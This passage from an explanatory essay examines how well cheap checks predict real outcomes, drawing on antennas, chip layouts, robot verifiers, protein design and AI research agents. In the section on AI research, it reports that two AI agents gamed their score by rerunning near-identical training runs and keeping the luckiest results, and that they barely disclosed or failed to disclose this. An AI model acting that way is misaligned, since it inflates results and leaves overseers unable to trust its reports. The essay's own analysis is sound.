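Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that NASA then moved the satellites to a much lower orbit, where the antenna also had to send some signal straight up. The four-armed shape could not do this because its symmetry leaves a dead spot directly overhead. Better simulation would not have prevented this failure, since the antenna met its original specification. The team changed how designs were scored and switched to a single arm without branches, partly because branching antennas had been hard to make precisely enough. They had a new prototype in less than a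 month, and it flew in March 2006.

Each satellite carried two antennas, so the team also measured pairs on a mock-up. Two antennas of a contractor's conventional design achieved 38% efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The comparison somewhat favours the evolved design, because the contractor had concentrated on a narrower range of angles. It is still good evidence of a real improvement, because the team measured efficiency instead of relying on the score that the search had optimised. Linden and colleagues also built an antenna element for a communications satellite and report that laboratory results matched the simulation well.

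### Does a layout score predict a good chip?

A cheap score is often several steps removed from the finished product. One stage of chip design is to place the macros, large blocks such as memories, before software adds the smaller components and routes the wires between them. Google's AlphaChip learns to do this by reinforcement learning. Routing every candidate would be slow, so its reward is based on a quick estimate of cost:

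$$\text{cost} = W + 0.5D + 0.5C$$

$W$ estimates the length of the wiring, $D$ how tightly packed the components are and $C$ how crowded the wires will be. Google researchers claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that the method matched or beat human designers on power, speed and area. Critics have disputed this ever since, partly because they doubt that a low score on these measures means a good chip.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a paper that they revised in late 2025, compared this cost with results from a commercial tool that places and routes everything. Here are five layouts of the same processor in a 7-nanometre research technology:

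| Layout made by | Cost (lower is better) | Wiring | Power | Total timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 m | 1.547 W | 425 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.908 | 8.9 m | 1.569 W | 1,449 ns |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.044 | 11.4 m | 1.609 W | 2,044 ns |
| RePlAce, an older program | 1.145 | 6.7 m | 1.540 W | 590 ns |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.5 m | 1.536 W | 357 ns |

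Simulated annealing is a traditional search method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the design worse. The timing shortfall is the total amount by which signals arrive late across the chip.

In the first three rows, which come from methods that optimise this cost, a lower cost goes with a better result on every measure. But the human expert's layout has the highest cost and the best results of the five, so a search that minimised the cost would have moved away from it. Nearly all of that layout's cost comes from $D$ and $C$, the penalties for packing and crowding, yet the commercial tool routed it with about as few rule violations as the pre-trained AlphaChip's layout. The cost therefore seems to have penalised crowding that did little harm.

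Cheng and colleagues also took 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor and measured how well the cost ranked them. Their correlations imply that, of two layouts, the one with the lower cost had shorter wiring about 70% of the time and used less power 66% of the time. For timing and area, the figure was 53–55%, barely better than chance. All 30 layouts had fairly low costs, and correlations are usually weaker among similar options. The weak correlations still matter because the later stages of a search involve choosing among layouts like these.

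In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who work on AlphaChip, had called an earlier version of this correlation study flawed. They consider pre-training on other chips AlphaChip's main advantage, and they objected that the critics had skipped it. They also objected that the critics had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training early and tested on old chip technology.

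Most of these complaints were reasonable, and the revised study largely addresses them. Cheng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained model, ten times as many collection processes as before, twice the suggested amount of training and 7-nanometre designs. Human experts still did better than the pre-trained model in five of six comparisons on large designs. Annealing achieved a lower cost than the pre-trained model in six of nine cases, but AlphaChip had better total timing in more than half of the nine. This is further evidence that cost doesn't predict timing.

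Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that three successive generations of Google's AI chips went to manufacture with 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts. They say the chip team took a long time to persuade and that Google would not damage a multibillion-dollar product to support a research paper. In a blind internal study in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties, but licence terms prevent Google from publishing the details.

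This record counts the layouts that Google adopted but not those its engineers rejected, and it doesn't compare the finished chips with ones laid out another way. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, the critic Igor Markov complains that the 2021 paper withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. Another critic, quoted in Communications of the ACM, asks why Google doesn't run the public benchmarks. Markov works for a company that sells competing tools, as Goldie and colleagues point out, but that doesn't affect the figures from Cheng and colleagues.

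Both sides could be right about their own evidence. Engineers can run a promising layout through the full tool before manufacturing it, so a cost that predicts timing badly can still help find useful candidates if engineers don't rely on it for the final choice. The public evidence shows that the cost is a poor guide to timing, but it doesn't establish whether AlphaChip beats Google's own designers on Google's chips. The "final" results in the critics' study are also predictions by a layout tool, so they don't measure the remaining gap between that tool and a working chip.

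### Robot checks under optimisation

Robots need checks in simulation and in the real world, and a check that works in one may not work in the other. A simulator records the exact position of every object, so a program can test whether the cup ended up on the shelf. A real robot has to estimate this from camera images, often with a learned verifier. *No Free Checker* compares about 150 robot verifiers and finds that the faster a check is and the fewer resources it uses, the less we can usually learn about the task from a high score.

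An accuracy figure for such a verifier applies only to the kind of recording it was tested on. In one study described in the survey, the same verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between real video and video generated by a world model. The researchers attributed the difference to visual errors in the generated video.

Much less is known about what happens when a robot is trained against one of these verifiers. All the accuracy figures and training gains in the survey came from behaviour that nobody had selected for fooling the verifier, and no shared benchmark measures how easily each verifier can be fooled. To measure this with the held-out panel it recommends, the survey proposes to report

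$$\frac{\text{gain according to the panel}}{\text{gain according to the training verifier}}$$

If the success rate rises from 40% to 90% on the training verifier but only from 40% to 55% on the panel, the ratio is 0.3, meaning that less than a third of the improvement shows up on the panel. The researchers note that the simulators and training software for this experiment already exist. Until somebody runs it, results from language models are the best available guide, and they give good reason to expect exploitation.

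### Ways to narrow the gap

Varying a simulator's parameters, as the antenna team did, favours designs that tolerate small errors, but it needs enough variations to be reliable. If a tenth of the manufactured copies of a design would fail, ten random variations will all pass 35% of the time, and it takes 29 to reduce that chance below 5%. The variations also have to include whatever will differ in reality. Bending the simulated wires, for example, could not have prepared the antenna for a new orbit.

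Safety margins are simpler, and they cover some errors that nobody has identified. But a margin that suits ordinary designs may be too small for a design found by a long search, because the search favours designs whose simulated scores are too high. A larger margin reduces this risk but rules out some good designs.

Developers can also test designs in stages of increasing fidelity, for example by screening a million with a quick formula, simulating the best thousand in detail and building ten. This saves a great deal of money if the formula keeps the good designs, but it can also reject them. Of the five chip layouts, the human expert's had the worst cost score, so a screen based on that score would have dropped it first. A sensible precaution is to send a few randomly chosen low scorers to the next stage to check whether the formula is rejecting good designs.

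Real-world measurements can correct a simulator's scores. *No Free Checker* describes a method for robots that runs a small number of trials both in simulation and in reality, then shifts the simulated success rate by the average difference. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 trials run both ways, it succeeds in 82% of the simulated ones and 64% of the real ones. The difference is 18 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 18 = 62%. Further training in the simulator can change the robot's behaviour and make this correction wrong, so the developers would need to repeat the real trials.

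Protein design relies heavily on this kind of correction. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five. According to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*, about 11% of the designs bound, which is the precision of the selection process.

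Such tests can show how well a computed score predicts binding. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 designs and 11 bind, nine from the higher-scoring half and two from the lower (an invented split). A high-scoring design then has roughly an 18% chance of binding, whatever confidence the software reported, and the next batch should contain more high-scoring designs. If nearly all the binders had come from the lower half, the tests would have shown that the score was misleading.

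### Which fields have small gaps

Among these examples, wire antennas probably have the smallest gap between simulated and measured performance. Physicists know the relevant equations well, the antennas have few parts, and engineers can measure their performance in a test chamber. But even for antennas, the evidence comes from a few designs by one group, which built only its best candidates.

Researchers have measured the gap between a chip layout's quick score and the results after routing, and it is large for timing. Chipmakers presumably know how closely their routing tools predict finished chips, but public comparisons of AlphaChip don't cover this. The evidence is weakest for robot verifiers, because nobody has measured how their errors grow when a robot trains against them.

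The gap in protein design is large too, but it does less harm because a failed protein costs little. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 26 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Engineers can't build 26 bridges to find one that stands, so they have to keep new designs close to structures that have already been measured, or pay for physical tests of the new parts.

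## When does more computing buy more real-world value?

A large computing budget pays for more attempts at a problem, but they are useful only if someone can tell which ones succeeded. Whoever can make the most attempts has a large advantage when an exact check exists. If the check is poor, most of the money may go to sorting good candidates from bad ones, often through physical testing that faster processors don't speed up.

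### Why a good check favours the largest budget

Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a problem has a one in 100,000 chance of success and an exact check recognises the successes. A university lab that can pay for 100 attempts has a 0.1% chance of solving the problem, while a company that can pay for a million is almost certain to solve it.

The attempts are independent, so the company can run them all at once. If that takes four hours, a rival with a thousandth as many machines would need more than five months.

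When a program does the checking, the only expense of a failed attempt is the computing that produced it. Leech and colleagues put the cost of a published result in OpenAI's October mathematics release at roughly $100 to $1,000. If each of the about 3,600 failures behind the release cost the same, the total was between $360,000 and $3.6 million. OpenAI can easily afford that, but few mathematics departments could.

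A bigger computing budget also gives a model more to learn from. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success. A laboratory that runs 1,000 groups gets about eight useful ones, while one that runs 100,000 gets about 800. Training on those groups makes later successes more likely, so the advantage can grow with each round of training.

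Cryptography is a good example of computing used under a strong check. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a way to effectively halve the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually count strength in bits, so an attack that once needed $2^{128}$ steps, for example, would need only $2^{64}$. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find this weakness, which two years of expert review had missed.

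Experts can check an attack much faster than they can find one, because they can follow the argument for how many steps it needs and try the attack on small keys. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The attack exposed the weakness before anyone had deployed HAWK.

A company with $10 million could pay for a hundred efforts of this size, at $100,000 each. But that figure comes from a single success, so the average cost of finding a flaw could be much higher, especially if some schemes have no flaw to find.

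### What it costs to make a check

For most other work, somebody has to pay for the check first. Three benchmark teams have published how much expert time or money went into theirs:

| Benchmark | Cost of experts | What the experts did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLE, tasks written by engineers | $4,663 per task | Wrote the request, project files and rubric | Applied the rubric |
| PLE, tasks built with agents | $3,157 per task | Reviewed the finished task and made it harder | Assembled the files, wrote the grader, attempted the task |
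| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 404 hours in total | Judged reported defects | Searched for defects |
| FrontierCode | More than 40 hours per task | Wrote the task, grading criteria and sample solutions | Suggested ways to game the criteria |

The two figures from Han and colleagues are the easiest to compare because they come from the same benchmark. Giving most of the construction to agents cut expert fees by about a third. The agent-built tasks also have more checks, about 30 each compared with 21, so the fee per check fell by roughly half. The true saving is smaller because the $3,157 covers only reviewing the tasks and making them harder. It leaves out the agents' computing and apparently the time engineers spent writing the original briefs.

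These fees make up a smaller share of a developer's spending the more often the developer uses the task. One attempt by the best system costs $17.18, so the fee for one expert-written task would pay for about 270 attempts. The fee is nearly all of the total cost for a developer who runs the task three times, but less than 3% for one who spends about $172,000 on 10,000 attempts in training. This is another advantage of a large budget, although 10,000 attempts are also more likely to expose a flaw that someone must pay to fix.

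Repairing a check can take much less time than writing one. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers judge the defects that AI audits flagged in 200 tasks, which took about two hours per task. The engineers were needed because they found that the reported defect wasn't real in 45 of the tasks, which they left unchanged. In 26 of those 45, an audit had wrongly flagged the instructions as giving away the answer.

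FrontierCode is one of the more labor-intensive examples. Its maintainers spent more than 6,000 hours on the 150 tasks in the first version, roughly three years of full-time work for one person. According to Lu and colleagues, each task author also had to write four solutions spread across the range of possible scores, to confirm that the criteria distinguished between them. A researcher at Cognition then reviewed every task.

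AI is clearly lowering the cost of producing the parts of a check, such as test inputs, project files, grading programs and trial exploits. The repair loop by Zeng and colleagues costs only a few dollars per task. AI has done much less to lower the cost of deciding what a check should reward. A maintainer still decides which faults would block a merge, and an engineer still confirms that a reference design is safe. Even if the agents' work on PLE were free, each task would still need about $3,000 of an expert's time.

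Better models may take over some of these decisions too, but developers would still need some human labels or measurements to check whether the models decide well.

### An example where computing hardly matters

Suppose a company is searching for a new battery material. In this invented example, each candidate costs $1 of computing, one in 100 is good, and a physical test costs $10,000. The company's simulator accepts every good candidate and 5% of the bad ones.

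On average, the company generates 100 candidates for each good one, at a cost of $100. The simulator accepts the good candidate and about five of the 99 bad ones. The laboratory therefore tests 5.95 candidates for every success, which costs $59,500. Each confirmed success costs about $59,600 in total, less than 0.2% of which is computing.

In general, if a candidate costs $c$, a physical test costs $T$, and $a$ is again the share of all candidates that the check accepts, then

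$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c + aT}{ps}$$

Computing is the larger expense only when $c$ is greater than $aT$. Here $c$ is $1 and $aT$ is $595. These are the effects of changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Computing | Physical tests | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $59,500 | $59,600 |
| Free computing | $0 | $59,500 | $59,500 |
| A model that is right twice as often | $50 | $34,500 | $34,550 |
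| Physical tests at half the price | $100 | $29,750 | $29,850 |
| A second check that shares many of the first one's errors | $100 | $38,800 | $38,900 |
| A second, independent check | $100 | $12,475 | $12,575 |
| A stricter check that also rejects nine in ten good candidates | $1,000 | $10,990 | $11,990 |

The second check has the same error rates as the first, and the table includes no cost for running it. If its errors are independent, it saves about $47,000 per success, so it would pay for itself after 11 successes even if it cost $500,000 to build. The row for shared errors uses a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues found among leading language models, and the check still saves about $20,700 per success.

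The stricter check, which accepts one good candidate in ten and one bad candidate in 10,000, is the best way to turn computing into value in this example. It needs ten times as many candidates but wastes very few laboratory tests, so it is worthwhile as long as a candidate costs less than about $54. Cheap computing is therefore much more useful to a company that can make its check stricter than to one whose highest scores come mostly from errors.

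The balance between computing and testing costs is very different in software. If the final test costs $1 instead of $10,000, each success costs about $106, of which $100 is computing. Halving the price of computing then nearly halves the cost of a success.

These figures also assume the error rates stay fixed. Training against the simulator could easily raise the 5% rate. If it rose to 20%, the laboratory would have to test about 21 candidates per success, and the extra computing would have raised the cost of each working material to roughly $208,000.

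### Does success in AI research follow checkability?

AI research should suit this approach because laboratories have huge amounts of computing power and much of their work produces a number, such as a benchmark score or the time a training run takes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines how much coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. Between March and October, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

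The success rate also depended on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

This gap is more likely due to the difficulty of writing serving code than to differences in how easy the work is to check. Serving code has to work across many machines under heavy load, and some faults appear only in conditions that are hard to reproduce. Both kinds of work are quite easy to check, since a failing training run often shows up in its measurements, and a developer can compare new serving code's output with the old version's and measure its speed. These figures don't refute Wei's law, which concerns how easily developers can train a model to do a task, but they do show that a task can be fairly checkable and still be too hard for current agents most of the time.

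The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". Of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, they credited people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

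*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it was much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

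Both agents had a score to optimise throughout, and they exploited it by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote that one set of reruns was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all, so people had to check every result by hand.

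The check was also slow. If, for illustration, one training run took 30 processor-hours, the budget would allow only 100 attempts, fewer than the neutron simulator can score in four seconds on a single ordinary processor core. When checks are this slow, a laboratory with ten times as much computing can make ten times as many attempts, but that is still far too few for a blind search.

Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training, but they didn't fully match it either. This suggests that carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one. The evidence is early and comes from a single research problem, and newer models may do better on others.

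*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tests agents on work that has no numeric score. In each of its two case studies, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The unpublished paper's authors then graded the work. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both results.

Agents have done much better when the goal is narrow and quick to measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that sped up a program for graphics processors by more than 15% over the best human version. The experts who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The same post gives Muon as an example of a deeper advance that came from people. Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's weights introduced in October 2024, reduced the time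 to train a small language model from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Training time is also easy to measure, so the availability of a check doesn't by itself explain the difference between the two advances. But agents were much weaker in 2024, so this comparison can't show that they would miss such an idea now.

AI seems to be speeding up some research. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the gains may not extend to research with vaguer goals. Epoch AI's Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on real work tasks, even though two of them have the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities.

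On this evidence, a good check helps a great deal but isn't enough. In the clearest successes, the check was also quick to run and the model was already fairly close to a solution.

### More code than software

The same question arises for software as a whole, where computing has made code much easier to write. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that downloads didn't rise to match.

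One explanation is that coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose coding made up 36% of that work, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast but changed nothing else. The total time per release would fall by about 23%, and releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and deal with users. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the study's upper figure of a 180% increase in activity, and more activity isn't the same as faster work.

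Developers might also be putting more into each release, which would improve the software without increasing the number of releases. The flat downloads are only some evidence against a large improvement, because people have limited time to try new programs and existing users may benefit without downloading anything new.

The number of releases is a better measure of what a company buying computing wants than the amount of code, and the number of people who use the result is better still. But releases and usage take longer to measure and are harder to attribute to any one change, so they make poor training rewards.

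### Could a new verifier release a compute overhang?

A compute overhang is available computing power that nobody has yet put to good use. If the obstacle is that results cannot be checked, a new verifier could in principle release a lot of value very quickly. A verifier is usually software, so a company can copy it to all its machines in a day, while a new data centre takes years to build.

How much is released depends on the verifier's errors. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 at some valuable problem is right, a company can generate a million attempts a day, and its experts can read ten (invented numbers again). The verifiers in this example accept every right answer:

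| Verifier | Answers accepted per day | Right answers the experts find |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | One every 1,000 days |
| Accepts 5% of wrong answers | About 50,000 | One every 50 days |
| Accepts one wrong answer in 100,000 | About 110 | Nine a day |

The company owns the same processors in all three cases. A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers is useful, but the experts still spend nearly all their time on wrong answers. The last verifier makes the experts 450 times as productive as the second does. If the company trusts it enough to use its accepted answers without having experts read them, it gets about 100 right answers a day.

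Such a jump requires a sudden fall in errors. While the verifier still accepts many more wrong answers than right ones, halving its error rate only doubles what the experts find. Improving the check through repeated audits and repairs, as Zeng and colleagues did, releases the overhang gradually. Introducing an exact check in a field that had none would release it much more abruptly.

The best argument for a sudden release is how quickly events moved in mathematics. OpenAI's October release came less than six weeks after the company began training the model behind it. But Lean had existed for more than a decade, so the new element was a model that could use it well. A field can have an excellent verifier and a lot of computing for years before anything dramatic happens, and a better model may then be the trigger.

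Large companies don't keep millions of processors idle, so they would have to take computing from other work to use a new verifier. This probably wouldn't delay them for long. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would hypothetically give up 30% of their team's computing to keep their coding agents, which suggests that researchers would readily move computing to more productive uses.

Physical testing is a more serious obstacle. If a new battery simulator identified a thousand promising materials overnight, a laboratory that could test 60 a year would take almost 17 years to test them all. Building more laboratories would help, but slowly. Sudden gains therefore seem most likely in mathematics, cryptography and making programs faster, where a computer can confirm most of the result. In engineering and medicine, the gains from even an excellent simulator would probably arrive over years.

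### Processors or private checks?

Anyone with enough money can rent processors, but a company can keep its simulators, test records and laboratories to itself. If these determine how accurate its checks are, they may be worth more than additional computing.

Suppose two battery companies can each test 60 candidate materials a year. The first screens candidates with only the original simulator. About one in six of the candidates it accepts is good, so it finds about ten working materials a year. The second also has an independent check, built from a decade of records of which materials failed and why, and it finds about 48. Doubling the first company's processors would still leave it with about ten, as long as it can already generate more promising candidates than it can test.

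Failed tests are especially valuable because they show where a simulator passes designs that it should fail. Companies seldom publish them, and a competitor can't reconstruct them by running the same faulty simulator more. Benchmark developers also keep checks private to prevent memorisation. Han and colleagues, for example, plan to withhold 56 of their 85 engineering tasks.

There are also good arguments that computing sometimes matters more than private test data. The most accurate checks are often public. Lean is free, and anyone can study a proposed cryptographic standard, so the company with the best model and the most computing has the advantage in those fields. More computing can also allow finer simulations or stricter checks, which partly make up for missing data. And test records become less useful as new designs differ more from the ones tested, so ten years of data on one battery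 chemistry may be of little use for another.

The richest laboratories could also buy the measurements they lack. At $10,000 a test, 10,000 physical tests cost $100 million, which is a lot for a battery start-up but not for a company that spends billions on data centres. But ten years of ageing data takes ten years to collect, so a laboratory that needs it sooner has to find someone willing to sell it. Old measurements may therefore be the hardest advantage to copy for products that have to last, such as bridges, batteries and medical implants.

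Another disadvantage of a private check is that outsiders can't audit it. Rebuilding the published model of the robotic welding workshop exposed an error that the original experts had missed, but nobody outside a company can rebuild a simulator they have never seen. Rising scores may therefore mislead the company for longer, and its customers can judge those scores only by testing the finished product.
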